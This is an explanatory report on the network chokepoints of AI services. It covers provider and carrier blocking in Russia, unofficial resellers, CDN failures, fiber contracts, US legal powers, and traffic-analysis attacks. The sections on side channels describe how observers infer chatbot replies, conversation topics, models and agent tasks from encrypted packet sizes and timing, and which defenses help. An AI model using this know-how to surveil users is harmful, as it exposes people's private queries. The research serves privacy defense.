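Small measurement devices that volunteers host in many networks could provide better measurements. A post on a RIPE mailing list describes tests in which about half of these devices in Russia couldn't complete a TLS handshake with facebook.com, although DNS, the routes to Facebook and connections to YouTube all worked. The handshake also failed when the test used Facebook's IP address instead of its name. Simple SNI filtering wouldn't explain that, and the post gives no firm explanation. A similar test of chatgpt.com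 on 6 September would have shown which networks cut the connection. Russians now have less access to such evidence because Russia has blocked OONI's public database.

When journalists asked Roskomnadzor about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, it replied that it had imposed no restrictions and could act only on decisions by authorized bodies, according to Moskva News Agency's *Роскомнадзор не ограничивает доступ к нейросети DeepSeek*. That reply doesn't establish what happened to ChatGPT.

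### When the AI company refuses the user

Weeks later, many Russians lost access to Claude because Anthropic enforced its existing rules against users in Russia, not because carriers blocked traffic. *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude* (Verpeta, 2026), published on 22 October, quoted a specialist at MWS AI, a Russian AI company, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had such rules but had not always enforced them. The specialist also reported that some business users of Claude had already lost access.

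MWS AI estimated that Anthropic had cut off up to 90% of Russian accounts by 1 December, according to CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026). It based the estimate on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying users. This evidence suggests that the restrictions were widespread, but the exact share is uncertain.

A provider can enforce such a decision in ways that a carrier cannot, such as by checking identity documents. Some Claude users had to show a passport before their accounts would be restored, and a Russian passport didn't help. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, but it can't supply an acceptable document. A check of the network address alone is easy to get around, and Iran's communications ministry did so for the whole country.

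Many Russian companies now buy access through resellers. The Moscow Times' *Россияне начали тратить сотни миллионов на «подпольный» доступ к ИИ после блокировок* (2026) reports that the number of unofficial sellers grew from almost none at the end of 2025 to about 50 by August 2026. The market was therefore growing before the wave of complaints in October, though Anthropic's restrictions increased demand. GPTunneL, a large Russian reseller, puts unofficial sales at 100 to 150 million rubles a month (roughly $1.2 to $1.7 million at September's exchange rate) and sales by legal resellers, which buy access through their own foreign companies, at about 700 million. GPTunneL has an interest in the comparison because it sells such services itself.

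Unofficial access can cost 70% less than the provider's own price, but the reseller may be able to read everything that passes through it. A source at a cloud company said some Chinese intermediaries charge a tenth of the official price and keep customers' questions and the answers to train their own models. Other Russian companies are avoiding American providers altogether. CNews reports growing interest in Chinese models and says more than half of companies plan to use open models more by spring 2027.

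### When a content delivery network fails

In November 2025, a Cloudflare outage took ChatGPT and Claude offline, although no carrier or state had interfered and access providers were still delivering their customers' requests. A VPN could not have restored access, because users connecting through another country would still have reached a Cloudflare machine with the same fault.

A CDN could also block a service on purpose, and more precisely than a carrier can, because it decrypts the site name that ECH hides from carriers. It could refuse all traffic for one AI company, or only requests from one country, without affecting its other customers.

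An AI company can reduce this risk by arranging a second CDN or a direct path to its own servers. During an outage, it would change its DNS records to send users to the backup, and service would return as cached records expired. The backup has to be set up in advance, with enough capacity and its own protection against attacks. A direct path also makes the service easier to block in countries that filter the internet, because a state can block the service's own addresses without cutting off the thousands of other websites that share the CDN's addresses.

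## What can someone who watches the traffic learn?

A carrier can't read encrypted requests and replies, but it can see the packets' sizes, times and endpoints, and traffic analysis draws conclusions from these. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes this leakage as a by-product of efficient design, not a defect in the encryption. A service could stop most of it by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, but this would use more bandwidth and delay its replies.

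| What an observer may want to know | What encryption hides | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| The content of a request | Words, images and sound | The length and rhythm of the reply |
| Who uses a service, and how much | The account and, with ECH, the site name | The customer's line, the server's address, the times and the amount of data |
| What a data center is doing | Gradients, parameters and files | On some links, the size and timing of transfers |

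An observer can also store the packets and hope to decrypt them later, since quantum computers may one day break the method the two ends use to agree on a key.

### Guessing replies from the lengths of words

Chatbots leak more than most websites because they send a reply while the model is still writing it. In early 2024, many services sent each token as soon as it was ready. Encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to a message:

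size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant.

An observer could therefore work out how many characters each token had. But a huge number of sentences can fit the same sequence of lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) give the example of "She has a ... and a ...", which has about 800,000 possible completions with one four-letter and one five-letter noun. They trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths into likely sentences, and gave it each guessed sentence as context for the next. Chatbots' recognizable style and repeated stock phrases made the guessing easier.

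Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which reviews this research, gives these figures as 27% and 53%. Weiss and colleagues found the weakness in 11 of the 16 services they examined, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Their method assumed English text and no padding (meaningless extra data that disguises a message's length). Cloudflare soon added padding of random length to its AI service, so the 2024 figures no longer apply to every chatbot.

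### Whisper Leak

An observer can learn the topic of a conversation without reconstructing any words. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this on 28 models from major providers. Their target topic was whether money laundering is legal. They used a language model to write 100 versions of the question and sent each version 100 times to every model, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each reply, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them. They then trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to recognize the topic from this data, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

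A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into one score, for which 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. In their summary, they put all 17 above 98%, slightly more than their detailed results support.

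Message sizes revealed more than timing. For the French model Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a nearly perfect score, while timing alone gave 64%. Google's Gemini models were harder to classify, at 82 to 84%, perhaps because they sent about 18 to 56 tokens at a time. Grouping tokens can't be the whole explanation, since Amazon's Nova Pro sent single tokens and scored only 77.5%.

### The problem of false alarms

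Almost half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering. In real traffic the share would be tiny, and a classifier that rarely makes mistakes could still flag far more innocent conversations than relevant ones. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. In that case

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate).

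The researchers projected 100% precision for 17 models at a recall of 5 to 20%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, concludes that a government or access provider could reliably identify people who ask about a sensitive topic. Both accounts caution that the figures are projections from limited data.

That caution deserves more weight than either account gives it. The published figures fit a test on about 2,300 unrelated conversations, so "100% precision" would mean no false alarms in 2,300 attempts. With a single false alarm, precision at 5% recall falls to

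0.05 / (0.05 + 10,000 / 2,300) ≈ 1%.

Suppose a carrier watches 10 million unrelated conversations and 1,000 about money laundering. At that error rate, it would find 50 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag more than 4,000 others. A classifier with the same error rate would make no mistakes in a test of 2,300 conversations about 37% of the time, so the experiment can't rule out that rate.

The method is more dangerous for someone already under suspicion. If one in ten of a person's conversations is about the topic, the same classifier has a precision of about 93%. McDonald and Bar Or expect an observer to gain confidence by watching several conversations from one user. Their classifiers also improved with more training data. Noise and variety in real traffic would make the topic harder to identify.

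iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that anyone has used Whisper Leak outside research. This is weak reassurance, because recording traffic leaves no trace on the user's device or the AI company's servers.

### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defenses in August, and Mistral did so in September. Microsoft followed in October for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud. Some providers declined to act, and others never responded. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral now add text of random length to the messages that carry a model's reply.

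Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk on Azure practical. In the researchers' test, padding reduced the score for one Azure model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Even a small drop like this can mean far more false alarms from the classifier when the topic is rare.

The researchers also tried two other defenses on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Inserting dummy packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. An AI company can handle that increase for text, since even three times the traffic of a million simultaneous replies would fit on one 800 Gb/s wavelength. A service can also wait and send the whole reply at once. An observer can then analyze only the reply's total length and the delay, but users wait longer for the first word.

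Defenses may be weaker in apps that other companies build on these models. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of setting up such services and found full defenses in only one. In medical and legal apps, the researchers recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation, including parts of the user's question. Their observer could collect examples from the same app beforehand, and the conversations covered a fairly narrow range of subjects. A reconstruction counted as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. The result therefore doesn't mean that an observer can read 70% of what people write to ChatGPT.

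Padding doesn't hide timing, and some methods for speeding up inference make timing more revealing. In speculative decoding, the system drafts several tokens with little compute and has the main model check them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives in larger groups. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes tests of four such methods in which random guessing would have been right 2% of the time. Even with the models set to vary their replies, the observers were right between 24% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the method.

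### Recognizing the model and the task

In the largest follow-up of 2026, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open-weight models. From the encrypted traffic, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the category of the request, such as summarizing or writing code, with 76.7%. In a stricter test with new requests, in which the classifier used only the traffic from the replies, accuracy on the category fell to 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six categories.

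The pattern of bursts, groups of packets that travel in the same direction without interruption, was the most useful clue to the model's identity. Bursts alone identified the model 94% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found that the burst pattern comes from the application rather than the user's access network, which suggests a classifier could work across different connections.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the traffic of teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and fixing software. They identified the task from this traffic with up to 90.7% accuracy. With the traffic of only one agent, accuracy was still 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organized. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when a classifier trained on one form of organization was tested on another.

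These tests were easier than real surveillance. The researchers ran fairly small models on their own server, and the classifier always chose from a list that contained the right answer. A carrier would encounter unfamiliar models and requests, mixed with other traffic. Changing the wording around a request reduced accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%.

### Who uses a service, and how much

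An access provider doesn't need a classifier to learn which of its customers use ChatGPT. It knows who pays for each line and can usually see which service a connection goes to, unless ECH hides the site name and many services share the IP address. It can't tell which person in a household or office is using the service.

The amount of data gives a rough measure of use. At 398 to 440 bytes per token, 4.4 megabytes of streamed replies correspond to about 10,000 tokens. Padding makes the estimate less accurate, and images or files can add far more data than the text. A carrier near an AI company's own servers can't easily identify the people behind the addresses it sees, but it could use the service's total traffic to estimate its growth or busiest hours, which competitors and investors might value. If a CDN sits in front of the service, the carrier there sees many companies' traffic mixed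 together, while the CDN company can count the service's requests exactly.

A VPN hides the destination from the access provider but reveals it to the VPN company. The access provider can still see packet sizes and timing to some extent, though other traffic in the same tunnel makes them harder to interpret.

Agents may reveal more about their users than chatbots do, because people choose specialized agents for particular purposes. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a system that identifies which agents a person uses over time, then infers personal attributes from them. It scored 0.866 out of 1 at identifying agents, on a measure that combines precision and recall. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists the drawbacks of this approach for companies that want to find unauthorized agents on their networks. They need a recording point on the path and a classifier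 trained for each agent and provider, and the result is a probability that doesn't identify a particular program or user.

### Why companies encrypt the links between data centers

A user's encrypted connection ends when it reaches the service's servers. The data may then travel to another data center, and someone on that route can read it unless the company encrypts it again. Before 2013, Google and Yahoo often didn't encrypt it, because they regarded the links between their data centers as part of their private networks.

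On 30 October 2013, the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data from the links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. The report drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The agencies collected the data outside the United States, where a telecommunications company that the documents didn't name gave them secret access. According to one document, the program, called MUSCULAR, sent the NSA more than 181 million new records in 30 days. An NSA sketch of Google's network marked the server where encryption ended and the data continued in readable form.

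The agencies needed only access to the fiber and didn't have to break any encryption or enter a data center. Google had already begun encrypting its links and sped up the work that year. Microsoft announced similar plans in December 2013, and Yahoo finished encrypting traffic between its data centers by the end of March 2014.

The same weakness would harm an AI company even more. Links between sites carry users' conversations, and in multi-site training they also carry checkpoints and complete copies of the model. A trillion-parameter model takes 20 seconds to cross an 800 Gb/s wavelength, so anyone who copied the traffic for that long would have the whole model if it was unencrypted.

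Where a company encrypts the link between two sites affects what traffic analysis can show. MACsec, a common standard, encrypts each frame (the unit in which network equipment sends data over a link) as it leaves a switch or router. This hides the contents, but whoever carries the signal can still see the frames' sizes and the pauses between them. Optical equipment can instead encrypt everything on a wavelength, including the filler it sends when there is no data. An observer then sees a constant stream and can't tell a busy link from an idle one.

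Encryption protects data only from those without the keys. A customer that leases dark fiber can keep the keys itself. If the customer instead buys encryption as part of a lit service, the carrier may hold the keys, so a customer that doesn't trust the carrier has to encrypt the data before handing it over.

### Could an observer recognize a training run?

If the company uses frame-by-frame encryption, ordinary multi-site training should have a distinctive rhythm. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, every link carries about 1.15 petabits of gradients once every five seconds or so, for more than three months. An observer who measured this could see when the run started, paused and ended. The size of the bursts would also give an estimate of the model's size:

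parameters ≈ data per exchange / bits per value = 1.15 Pb / 16 b ≈ 72 trillion.

The observer would have to guess the bits per value, and guessing 8 instead of 16 would double the estimate. Computing and sending at the same time would blur the bursts. If the company split the model's layers between sites, the traffic would depend on the amount of text in each batch and on the model's internal design, so this formula wouldn't work.

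Inference split between data centers can also need terabits per second, but users' requests arrive at irregular times. Equal bursts at regular intervals would therefore be better evidence of training than volume alone. Backups also run on a schedule, but they are unlikely to run every five seconds for months.

Nobody appears to have published a test on real traffic between data centers. The closest research uses other signals. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in a data center's electricity use. It tests its methods on simulated power traces because real data is lacking, and it also considers loads that resemble training and operators who try to hide a run. Scher and Thiergart think traffic between chips inside a data center could help classify what a server is doing, but it may not distinguish training from inference because both divide work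 among chips. They also warn that an operator could split a large job into smaller ones that look harmless.

Low-communication training would weaken the signal between sites. With the original DiLoCo, the bursts could be 42 minutes apart. Newer versions send a steady stream. In the 10-gigawatt example, this stream could average about 2.5 Tb/s per link, compared with about 240 Tb/s for ordinary training (1.15 petabits every 4.8 seconds). If the sites also work at different speeds, as Decoupled DiLoCo allows, any remaining rhythm should be less regular. This traffic could look like ordinary file copying between data centers, and the company could add dummy data to make it constant.

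A carrier may be able to suspect large-scale training from the capacity a customer orders, without measuring any traffic. Few uses other than training justify several petabits per second between two sites. A company that uses low-communication training could order much less, so the carrier would lose this clue as well.

### When an intruder uses the carrier's access

Many governments require carriers to build in a way to monitor customers. American carriers, for example, must be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. These systems gather sensitive information in one place, including the names of people under surveillance, and an intruder who breaks in can use the systems too.

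This happened in the intrusions known as Salt Typhoon. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) says that the group is widely attributed to the Chinese government and has links to its Ministry of State Security. China denies involvement.

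The hacking campaign reached hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile largely avoided a wider breach because it detected the intruders early. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government was warned in about 2022 that poor security in the national networks had created a "perilous" situation. Three Chinese state-owned carriers also kept equipment, data center space and network links in the United States despite restrictions, according to a congressional investigation described in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One of their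 networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, though this doesn't prove that the carrier took part.

The public accounts of Salt Typhoon concern phone records and officials' communications, not AI services. An intruder with the same access could record traffic to a chatbot, but the packets would be encrypted, and the intruder would need methods such as Whisper Leak to learn anything about their content. Encryption doesn't hide ordinary phone calls and text messages from the carrier. In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the carriers' wiretap systems can't decrypt.

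## Does owning fiber free an AI company from carriers?

Encryption keeps a carrier from reading an AI company's data, but the carrier can still stop the data from moving. A company can reduce that power by controlling more of the line. It can buy capacity on a carrier's equipment, lease dark fiber, pay for a long-term right to use particular strands, or own the cable. Even a company that owns its cable usually depends on someone else for the land the cable crosses.

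### Who controls what along a line

| Form of control | Who can switch the line off | Who repairs the cable | Who controls the amplifier huts, ducts and rights of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity on a lit service | The carrier, from a control room | The carrier | The carrier and its landlords |
| Leased dark fiber, for up to about 5 years | The customer at its own equipment, or the carrier at the cable or huts | The carrier | The carrier and its landlords |
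| Long-term right of use, for 20 years or more | The same as for a lease, but the carrier has fewer legal grounds | Usually the carrier, for a yearly fee | The carrier and its landlords |
| Ownership | The owner | The owner or its contractor | The owner runs the huts, and landowners grant the rights of way |

A tenant of dark fiber controls little beyond its own equipment. FiberLight, an American fiber company, keeps title to the strands, chooses the route and does all the repairs under its *Dark Fiber Lease Product Rider* (2023). The customer may not enter a manhole, touch the cable or let anyone else use the strands. FiberLight can also order customers to stop using their fiber if it alone judges that conditions on its network pose an immediate threat to people or property, or that someone is violating a permit. The order lasts until FiberLight is satisfied that the problem is gone.

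The huts that house a line's amplifiers give a carrier another way to stop the line. Like undersea cables, long routes on land need equipment at regular intervals to boost the signal. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* describes a 622-mile route from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, with 13 amplifier sites, about one every 44 miles. Zayo owns all 13. A customer that puts its own amplifiers in a carrier's building depends on the carrier for electricity and access. FiberLight lets customers into its equipment space at any hour, but only with an escort. It can end a customer's use of the space on 30 days' notice if it loses its own right to the building.

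The compensation for an outage is small. FiberLight pays nothing for the first 18 hours, then 10% of the monthly charge, and 20% once an outage passes 24 hours. The customer has no other remedy for poor performance. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, idling all 3.7 million chips for a day would waste $89 million, even at only a dollar per chip-hour. The largest buyers can negotiate better terms, and a court might not apply this limit on compensation to a deliberate cut. But a carrier with this contract would lose little money by repairing a line slowly.

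An indefeasible right of use (IRU) gives the customer more security. It grants exclusive use of certain strands for about as long as the fiber lasts, typically 20 years. According to *Dark Fiber Transactions* (Lide, 2016), a guide for city lawyers, AT&T pioneered the arrangement in the 1960s for undersea cables. The customer pays almost the whole price at the start, so the carrier can't later cut it off for missing rent payments. Lide calls this about as close to a sale as a deal can get without transferring title.

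Paying in advance makes the carrier's bankruptcy a greater risk, and National Law Review considers it the most serious danger for an IRU holder. Whoever takes over the network will receive little more from a customer who has already paid, and could earn more by leasing the same strands to someone else. A customer who pays monthly is safer in this respect because the new owner wants the rent. In 2006 a New York bankruptcy court held that one IRU was a form of property, partly because the contract named the exact strands and let the customer, WorldCom, buy them for ten dollars after 20 years. The court limited its ruling to that contract, and Lide notes that few other courts have considered the question.

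Carriers themselves depend on landowners. Lumen (2026), an American carrier with over 340,000 route miles of fiber, reports in its annual filing that it needs permission from governments, railways, utilities and other landowners to keep equipment on their property. Many of these permissions expire within five to ten years, so a customer's 20-year right to use the fiber can outlast the carrier's right to keep it there. Law Insider's *Common use of Required Rights Clause in Contracts* includes a clause that requires the fiber's owner to keep all such permissions in force. If the owner has to move the cable anyway, customers pay a share of the cost based on how many strands they hold.

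An AI company that builds its own cable no longer needs the carrier, but it has to deal with these landowners itself. It also needs its own repair crews or a contractor, and the contractor may be a carrier.

### Fiber miles and separate routes

Fiber mileage includes the length of every strand in a cable, so it can overstate the length of separate routes. If the 120,000 miles that Microsoft deployed for its AI network are fiber miles, they could cover 1,200 miles of route with 100-strand cable or 10,000 miles with 12-strand cable. The network could therefore be a single long line or span the country. Microsoft's total mileage grew by more than 25% in a year. If all 120,000 miles were additions, the company had fewer than 480,000 before, but its count also includes some older fiber that it repurposed.

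Zayo has 32 million fiber miles on 224,000 route miles, an average of about 143 strands, according to *Organizations That Treat Networks as an AI Afterthought Will Struggle*, a press release for its 2026 report on demand. Its 8,000-mile construction program has 15 million fiber miles, nearly half as many as the whole network, on about 1/28 of the distance.

Route miles can mislead as well. Swan's *AI Changing the Commercial Model for Fiber Build* describes the program as 8,000 miles of new long-haul fiber. Six new routes, including Atlanta to Ashburn and Omaha to Chicago, account for only about 3,000 of those miles. The other 5,000 or so add fiber along ten corridors where Zayo already has a network. The added fiber increases bandwidth, but a flood or an excavator could still cut the old and new cables together if they run side by side.

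A second route is worth much less if it shares a trench with the first. Suppose each of two lines is out of service 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.9 hours a year.

If half of each line's outages come from cuts in a shared trench, both are down together for at least 44 hours.

Buying lines from two carriers doesn't guarantee that they run in separate trenches. FiberLight reserves the right to lease parts of its network from other owners, and Lumen leases a substantial part of its fiber from other communications companies. A customer with two contracts may therefore have both lines in one cable, whose owner could interrupt both. To find out, the customer has to compare detailed maps from both carriers. FiberLight supplies drawings of a customer's line only after the customer has accepted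 it, so the customer may not discover an overlap until then.

A single carrier may run both paths of a connection that has two separate routes. KT, for example, sells its lines between South Korean AI data centers with two separate paths, according to IEEE ComSoc. That protects a customer from a broken cable but not from a decision by KT, which runs both paths.

### How long a replacement takes

A carrier's refusal harms a customer only until the customer can replace the line. If another carrier has unused fiber between the same two places, the replacement may need only new equipment and short connections at each end. Even this can take months. FiberLight's customers can cancel an order for late delivery only once it is 90 days overdue, which is almost as long as the 100-day training run in Epoch AI's hypothetical.

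If nobody has spare strands, someone has to build a new route. This usually takes more than a year because the builder needs permits and rights of way before digging. Carriers have rarely built new routes recently. Lumen's planned line from Seattle to Minneapolis is the company's first major new long-haul route in decades, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026).

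Meanwhile, buyers are using up existing fiber. Zayo analyzed purchases by nearly 6,000 customers and found that demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled between 2024 and 2025. Carriers and hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centers) made 95% of the long-haul purchases. These figures cover only Zayo's customers, and Zayo benefits if buyers expect a shortage. But other carriers report similar interest. Verizon has its dark fiber agreement with Google, and Reuters' *Verizon, AWS expand tie up with new fiber network* (2025) reports that Verizon will also build fiber routes between Amazon's data centers.

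Mergers can leave customers with fewer carriers to choose from, even when the cables stay the same. In May 2026 Zayo completed its purchase of Crown Castle's fiber business, which had about 90,000 route miles, mostly within cities. A data center that had bought one line from each company for redundancy now has two lines from Zayo.

### A hyperscaler, a smaller AI cloud and a research cluster

Google is in the strongest position of the three. IEEE ComSoc reports that Google has more than two million miles of lit fiber and has invested in 33 undersea cables. Mauldin says it already moves computing work between data centers according to where power and chips are available, so losing one line doesn't necessarily leave chips idle. Owning fiber has made Google less dependent on any one carrier, but it still needs carriers. It relies on Verizon's routes because it can't build its own fast enough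 to keep up with its data centers.

A smaller AI cloud company, or neocloud, rents out AI chips and often has no long-distance network of its own. Data Center Frontier points out that it also has to start earning money from its expensive chips quickly. If it chooses a site for its cheap electricity and finds only one carrier there, it can't wait a year for another. The carrier can then charge a high price for the line or for renewing the lease. The company has more bargaining power before it commits to the site, when it can still choose a place with two independent routes.

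A national research cluster typically connects through a research and education network, a nonprofit carrier that serves universities and public laboratories. Many of these networks lease fiber from commercial carriers, so a cluster often depends on both. Its operator places few large orders but can appeal to the government, which may fund the network and license the carriers. A cluster that trains on one site also has less to lose, because training can continue without the outside link. Researchers elsewhere would lose access to the machine, though, and any joint run with another center would have to stop or continue separately at each site.

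### What happened when two carriers left Russia

On 4 March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American transit provider Cogent began to disconnect its Russian customers. Three days later, Lumen announced that it would do the same, according to *Updated*, Madory's post for the monitoring company Kentik. Lumen was the largest international transit provider to Russia. Its customers included the state-owned Rostelecom and all three major mobile operators, Krebs on Security (2022) reports. Madory said that no backbone carrier had ever disconnected its customers in such a large country.

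Russia stayed online. Without Cogent, Rostelecom could still buy transit from Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Arelion and, for the moment, Lumen, according to Converge Digest's *Kentik* (2022). As of 10 March, ThousandEyes' *Russia and the Global Internet* (2022) found no sign that connections to Russia were constrained, but that was only three days after Lumen's announcement.

Longer measurements gave similar results. *Internet Performance in the 2022 Conflict in Ukraine* used about 600 measurement devices in Russia and 200 in Ukraine over more than three months. Latency rose and many more packets were lost in Ukraine, but hardly anything changed in Russia. The devices contacted K-root, a DNS service with servers in many countries, so some Russian devices may have reached a nearby server. Their results would then reveal little about international links. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian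 Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022) used routing data and found that the number of Russian address blocks increased. It attributes the small effect of the withdrawals to the many other transit providers.

The two carriers did reduce Russia's choices. Campbell and Gahnberg's *Internet Impact Brief* (2022), a paper for the Internet Society, described Cogent's decision as the loss of one international path, which could matter because Cogent's customers included some of Russia's largest networks. But the withdrawals are difficult to separate from ordinary changes. LACNIC's *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* compares links to Russian networks on 1 February and 19 March. Cogent lost eight and gained none, while Lumen lost seven and gained two. Arelion, one of Rostelecom's alternatives, lost 13 and gained six. Transit contracts usually run for a year, so some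 links could have disappeared later, when customers or carriers did not renew.

Rostelecom would have been isolated only if all its transit providers had refused it at about the same time and it had no other routes through neighboring networks. Cogent apparently wanted to limit Russia's capacity for cyberattacks, not take the country offline, according to a CNN report cited in the study of internet exchanges.

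A text-based AI service could probably survive the loss of one transit provider in the same way. A million simultaneous text replies need only 160 to 176 Gb/s, which other large carriers can supply. The links in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example carry 6 Pb/s, over 30,000 times as much, and no other carrier is likely to have that much spare capacity between the same two sites.

### When a network asks to be paid

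An access provider has leverage that Cogent and Lumen lacked, because nobody else can deliver traffic to a home connected only to its network. Meta kept its service running through a transit provider after its direct link with Deutsche Telekom ended. But the new route still led into Telekom's network, and Meta's subsidiary lost in court over the €30 million.

Telekom was also under pressure, because many of its customers use Instagram and WhatsApp and might switch providers if these worked badly. A very popular chatbot would have similar protection, but a new AI service would have much less, since few people would switch providers for an app they had barely heard of.

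Charges that rise with traffic would also cost a text service much less than a video service with the same number of users. AI companies would have more at stake in such a dispute if people switched from typing to live video.

### The case that big buyers now have the upper hand

Hyperscalers buy so much fiber that a carrier may need them more than they need that carrier. Lumen signed another $700 million of contracts for private AI connections in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total above $13.5 billion (Narcisi, 2026, *Lumen CEO*). Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth* reported a year earlier that hyperscalers made up most of these customers. Lumen's finance chief told Reuters reporter Babu that $1 billion of contracts signed in October 2025 came largely from one client. Lumen lost $265 million in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have strong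 reasons not to offend such a client.

These buyers can also build their own infrastructure. Lumen tells investors that some hyperscalers have already done so, which makes them less reliant on its network, and that losing large contracts would hurt its results. Buyers can also influence which routes get built. Swan explains that carriers traditionally built a route and then looked for customers, whereas NVIDIA committed to Zayo's new fiber before construction. Zayo will still own and operate the fiber.

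Lumen needs hyperscalers for growth and construction money, but most of its regular income comes from elsewhere. Its revenue fell by 12% in a year, but Estrada (2026), in *Lumen CFO expects up to $1.5 billion from legacy copper*, attributes most of the fall to the sale of its consumer fiber business to AT&T. Sales of the newer business services that include the AI contracts grew by 10%. In late 2025, Lumen expected the private connections it had sold to bring in $400 to $500 million of recurring revenue by the end of 2028. If that is a yearly figure, it equals about 4% of its current revenue.

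Verizon depends even less on AI companies. It owns over 500,000 route miles of fiber, according to Lightwave's *Verizon takes on $1B dark fiber data center deal with Google*. Google's contract is worth well over a billion dollars, but New Street Research analyst David Barden called the business "still small in the grand scheme."

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, while several carriers want the contract. Once it has built data centers around a route and paid for 20 years of use, it can't easily get its money back or move the buildings. The carrier still has reason to treat it well if it expects more orders, and a lawsuit from a company as rich as Google would be expensive. A carrier is therefore unlikely to cut off one of the largest buyers over a commercial dispute. These incentives protect such buyers much less if a government orders the carrier to disconnect the line,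 because the carrier could lose its license by refusing.

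## Which laws let governments order carriers to disconnect, slow or monitor traffic?

The United States government can revoke a carrier's license, shut down communication lines in wartime and compel companies to help with surveillance. Congress wrote most of these powers to cover companies that sell communications to the public, so an AI company that runs its own fiber between two data centers falls outside some of them. The table lists the main federal powers as of December 2026.

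| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Role of the courts | Private inter-site link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier licenses (section 214) | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | A finding that the service is against the public interest | Appeal after the decision | Usually not |
| Cable landing licenses | FCC, with the State Department's approval | Every cable needs one; security is a ground for refusal | Appeal after the decision | Yes, if it runs undersea to another country |
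| Technology supply rules | Commerce Department | A risky supplier tied to a foreign adversary | Lawsuit after the decision | Yes, if it uses that supplier |
| Wartime control (section 706) | President | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Constitutional challenge; suits over compensation | Probably |
| Wiretap capability | Congress set the duty; a judge normally approves each criminal wiretap | Standing duty | Approval in advance | Exempt from the duty, but not from wiretap orders |
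| Section 702 surveillance | Intelligence agencies, under rules a court approves yearly | Foreign intelligence about non-Americans abroad | A special court approves the rules and hears challenges | Probably |

### Licenses for carriers and cables

Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires common carriers, companies that offer to carry anyone's communications for a fee, to get the FCC's permission to build or operate interstate and international lines. The FCC decides whether "public convenience and necessity" require the line, and it considers national security as part of that test. Carriers must apply for an international license, and the FCC asks Team Telecom, a committee of security agencies, for advice. For domestic service, the FCC gave all carriers permission in advance in 1999 but kept the power to withdraw it.

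The FCC has used section 214 against several carriers under Chinese state control. It refused an international license to China Mobile's American subsidiary in 2019, revoked the licenses of China Telecom's subsidiary in 2021, and revoked those of Pacific Networks, ComNet and China Unicom's subsidiary in 2022. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) recounts its findings that the Chinese government could influence these companies and that no conditions would sufficiently reduce the risk. Federal appeals courts upheld all the revocations. The China Telecom case took more than a year, so this power is better suited to lasting exclusion of a carrier than to responding to an emergency.

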